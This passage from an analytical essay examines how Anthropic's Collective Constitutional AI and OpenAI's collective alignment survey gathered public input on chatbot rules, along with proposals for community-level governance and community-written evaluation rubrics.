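Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything irrelevant, which left 275. Software then sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying its support in the two groups:

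score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A rule with 90 percent support in one group and 85 percent in the other scores 0.77. A rule with 95 and 70 percent scores 0.67, although its average support is above 80 percent. The cutoff was 0.723, so only the first rule would get in. The researchers chose that cutoff because it gave the public list 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's list, and they hoped matching the number would keep the training comparable.

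The formula stops a large group from imposing rules on another group that votes differently, but it gives much less protection to a small community whose members are spread across both groups. If a rule harms 5 percent of each group and everyone else approves of it, the rule still scores 0.90 and easily passes. A rule that only those 5 percent care about will fail if most other people vote "unsure".

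Small communities can still benefit when other people support them. For example, the public list included a principle about being accessible to people with disabilities that Anthropic's list lacked.

### What changed at Anthropic

The two models had the same training data and settings and differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's list was less biased on all nine measures in a standard test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics. The public's model was also more willing to answer some questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused.

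This is unusually good evidence of influence because, unlike most participatory projects, it includes a comparison with a version built without the public's input. But the two lists also differed in how they were written. Anthropic's list repeated some ideas and mostly described what to avoid, whereas the public's list had no duplicates and mostly described what to do. Anthropic's staff might have reduced bias by a similar amount by rewriting their own list in the same style.

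Both models were for research, but the exercise also affected a commercial product. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, published in March 2024, the company added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. The change is real but small compared with the 95 ideas on the public's list. Anthropic has since replaced Claude 3, so the model card can't show whether later models kept the principle.

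Huang and colleagues report that they left out many statements because they had too little support across the two groups, and others because they asked for something a constitution couldn't provide, such as a chatbot that reports illegal activity. Suresh and colleagues object that Anthropic dropped the controversial statements, including ones on whether a model should put individual or collective good first. A consensus rule does tend to remove the questions on which public input could matter most and keep views a company could probably predict without a vote, such as that people want honest answers. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between the remaining principles.

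The researchers recruited separate human raters through a data-labeling company to compare the finished models, so the participants did not judge the result. They had no chance to point out that a principle had lost its meaning when the researchers merged it with another or reworded it for training.

### What OpenAI accepted and refused

OpenAI showed people invented requests to a chatbot on sensitive subjects and asked which answers they preferred. It didn't ask them to read its rulebook, the Model Spec, but then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to it. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

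The 80 percent figure is weaker support for the rulebook than it looks. OpenAI chose the prompts. The model that applied the rules had also already learned from human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the rules. OpenAI acknowledges both problems.

The company turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether the wording brought the rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. Staff then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest.

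OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the announcement, lists one change that OpenAI adopted and two requests that it did not:

- *Political content for a broad audience.* The Spec already allowed general persuasive content. The new wording makes clear that this applies whatever the topic, including a particular politician, party or campaign.
- *Political content tailored to particular people.* Many participants wanted more of this. OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
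- *Erotica for consenting adults.* A large share of participants supported this, and OpenAI had already intended to allow it. The company put it off until it had done more research and product work on safeguards.

A separate summary, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describes the same three decisions. OpenAI accepted a clarification of something it already allowed and refused the request that would have changed its policy. This resembles the pattern in Spanish local government, where officials were more likely to adopt public proposals that fitted existing practice.

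The refusal may still have been right. Someone who sees one persuasive message written for one voter has little reason to think about what would happen if a campaign sent a million of them. But participants overlooked that risk partly because OpenAI had asked them to judge single answers. OpenAI could have explained the risk and asked them again.

It is also hard to tell whether the survey changed ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI trains its models toward the Spec, but *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. The article credits public feedback with many changes to the Spec since 2024. However, that feedback includes feedback forms and public criticism as well as organized exercises, so the survey's contribution is unclear.

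### The same people, but a different question

OpenAI went back to many of its participants, which few AI projects do. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that 685 people, roughly two thirds of those in the original survey, took part in a follow-up, along with 297 new participants.

In the original survey, participants had also rated and written criteria for a good answer to each prompt. For the follow-up, a model rewrote the most popular answer to each of 140 prompts twice, once to meet more of the criteria and once only to make it clearer and more helpful. Participants then ranked the three versions. They preferred the answer that scored better on the criteria a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The criteria therefore reflected some of what people wanted, but were only a rough guide to any one person's choice.

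This second round tested the criteria, not OpenAI's decisions. In its account of the survey, the company had admitted that it did not check its final proposals with participants, so it might have misread what they meant. The returning participants could have confirmed or corrected its interpretation, but they were asked to rank new answers instead.

The researchers released the criteria in a full version, which keeps conflicting views, and a short version with up to four compatible criteria for each prompt. The difference can matter to a small community. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes one criterion in favor of relevant Islamic context and another against religious commentary unless the user wants it. The short version includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among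 participants. Because they published both versions, anyone can see what the short one leaves out.

### Could participants have stopped anything?

The companies did not let participants veto a model. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the invitation as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", which takes the chatbot for granted. OpenAI's participants could reject an answer.

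OpenAI also gave participants less influence over some parts of the Spec than others. The Spec contains firm rules and, below them, defaults that users or developers can override. The company said that the higher a rule ranked, the less likely public input was to change it. Participants therefore had the least influence over the rules that nobody can opt out of, and the most over the defaults, which many users can already change themselves. Defaults still matter, since most people probably never change them.

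An earlier OpenAI project suggested a larger role for the public. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project ran a pilot with OpenAI in which members of the American public ranked the risks of AI. According to OpenAI Forum's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, the results would inform "model evaluations and release criteria". Public input on release criteria could in principle delay a model. In January 2024, OODA Loop reported that OpenAI was forming a team to collect public input on how its models behave and "encode" it into products. The 2025 survey followed that narrower plan, and OpenAI's staff still approve every change to the Spec.

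Many objections to general-purpose models have nothing to do with how a chatbot answers. An artist may object to a company training on her work, and a town may object to a data center. Neither could usefully raise their objection by ranking four answers to a prompt. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover a company's organizational or governance decisions, and that it could do harm by distracting people from those decisions.

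### The companies' case

The companies can reply that a cross-section of the public is fairer than a few organized groups. A company that negotiated with advocacy organizations would mostly hear from people with staff, lawyers and time. The people who speak at American city council meetings are an unusual minority, and there is no reason to expect a meeting at an AI company's headquarters to draw a more representative group. In Anthropic's exercise, all participants could vote and propose rules on the same terms. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people who disagree about values may still accept principles that come from a fair process.

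This argument about whom to ask is strong when a rule affects everyone in much the same way, such as a rule on how a chatbot should express uncertainty. It is weaker when the harm falls on a few people, since even a sample of 1,000 may include nobody from a very small community, and one or two members can't win a vote.

The samples were also less representative than they sound. Anthropic screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had struggled with the task in a pilot. OpenAI required participants to read English. Both decisions made the exercises easier to run, but they left out people whom AI may affect even though they know little about it.

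The companies also argue that they publish more than most. Anthropic's researchers released the votes, code and both constitutions. OpenAI released its data and described changes it had adopted and requests it had not. None of the four urban AI projects whose records Mushkani reviewed had fully documented which contributions led to which changes.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing dated versions of its rulebook, which let outsiders compare the text before and after the survey. Most city departments don't make such a comparison possible. Outsiders still can't see the company's private plans, however. OpenAI says its reviewers weighed the public's preferences alongside changes "already in flight", so it might have made some of the edits without the survey.

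### Between the model and the application

Suresh and colleagues propose giving communities power closer to where people use a model. They borrow their terms from carpentry:

- The *foundation* is the general-purpose model.
- The *subfloor* is a set of shared data, tests, rules and institutions for one field, such as health care or journalism.
- The *surface* is a particular application in a particular place.

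If fifty cities used chatbots built on the same model to answer questions about public housing, one city's applicants would have little hope of changing the model. But tenants' groups from all fifty could run a subfloor organization that collects difficult cases, such as families with irregular incomes, and tests every new version of the model on them. Each city's applicants would then decide, at the surface, whether they wanted a chatbot at all, and could use the shared tests instead of developing their own.

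A subfloor could also put pressure on the model's developer. In one of the proposal's three hypothetical cases, AI companies have used journalists' work for training. A single writer can't afford to fight this, but a union could assemble a licensed collection of its members' work and negotiate payment for all of them. A random sample of the public can't bargain the way an organized group can, which is a good reason for companies not to rely on surveys alone.

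The other two cases are about software that transcribes medical appointments and models that flag suspicious card payments. For the medical software, patient groups would pool recordings of different accents and dialects, so that each clinic wouldn't have to collect its own. For card payments, customers could report unfair refusals through hotlines, and working groups would look for patterns that a single customer couldn't see.

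The proposal's designers acknowledge problems with it. When a chatbot harms someone, it is unclear whether the developer, the subfloor organization or the local office is responsible. A subfloor that tried to cover something as broad as the English language would be nearly as remote as the company it was meant to check. Running a subfloor also takes a lot of work, which could fall on people who already have too little time. The proposal gives communities the most control over local uses, so a company could accept all of it and still decide alone what to train.

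### Letting communities write the criteria

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried something narrower that would fit at the subfloor level. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, they asked members of three communities what makes an AI image of an important object right or wrong. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft Research.

The communities were blind and partially sighted people in the United Kingdom and residents of two Indian states, Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Each considered two objects:

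| Community | Objects |
|---|---|
| Blind and partially sighted people in the UK | A guide cane and a braille notetaker |
| Residents of Kerala | The Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment, and the Chundan Vallam, a racing snake boat |
| Residents of Tamil Nadu | The Pallanguzhi, a board game, and the Mridangam, a drum |

In this study, community members helped define what the test should measure, whereas companies often bring people in at the end of testing to rate finished images. In hour-long online workshops, they explained how they knew and used each object and how they wanted pictures to show it. The researchers turned these explanations into a *rubric*, a list of criteria for scoring an image, and explored whether an AI model could apply it automatically.

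This approach suits general-purpose models for two reasons. The questions are concrete, so people can answer from experience. Someone who uses a guide cane every day knows what a picture of one should look like. A rubric can also be reused, so if a company releases a new image generator every few months, the community can apply the same criteria to each one.

Automatic scoring is the weak point. Johnson and colleagues found several limitations in the AI judges. In general, a model that has seen few pictures of snake boats may misapply a good rule about them. Community members would therefore need to check a sample of the scores themselves, and again whenever the judge changed.

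The participants also had limited power. Members of the research team who belonged to each community chose the objects, and the study was designed to measure images, not to change a commercial image generator. The workshops covered how a model should depict an object, but not whether it should depict the object at all. A company could also use the criteria to improve a product and give the community nothing in return, much as in the invented case of the Vietnamese activist.

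The communities could reduce that risk by keeping control of the rubrics. They could license the rubrics on conditions, as Te Hiku Media does with its recordings, or score each new model themselves and publish the results. Neither would force a company to fix a bad image, but buyers and journalists could at least see which models had failed.
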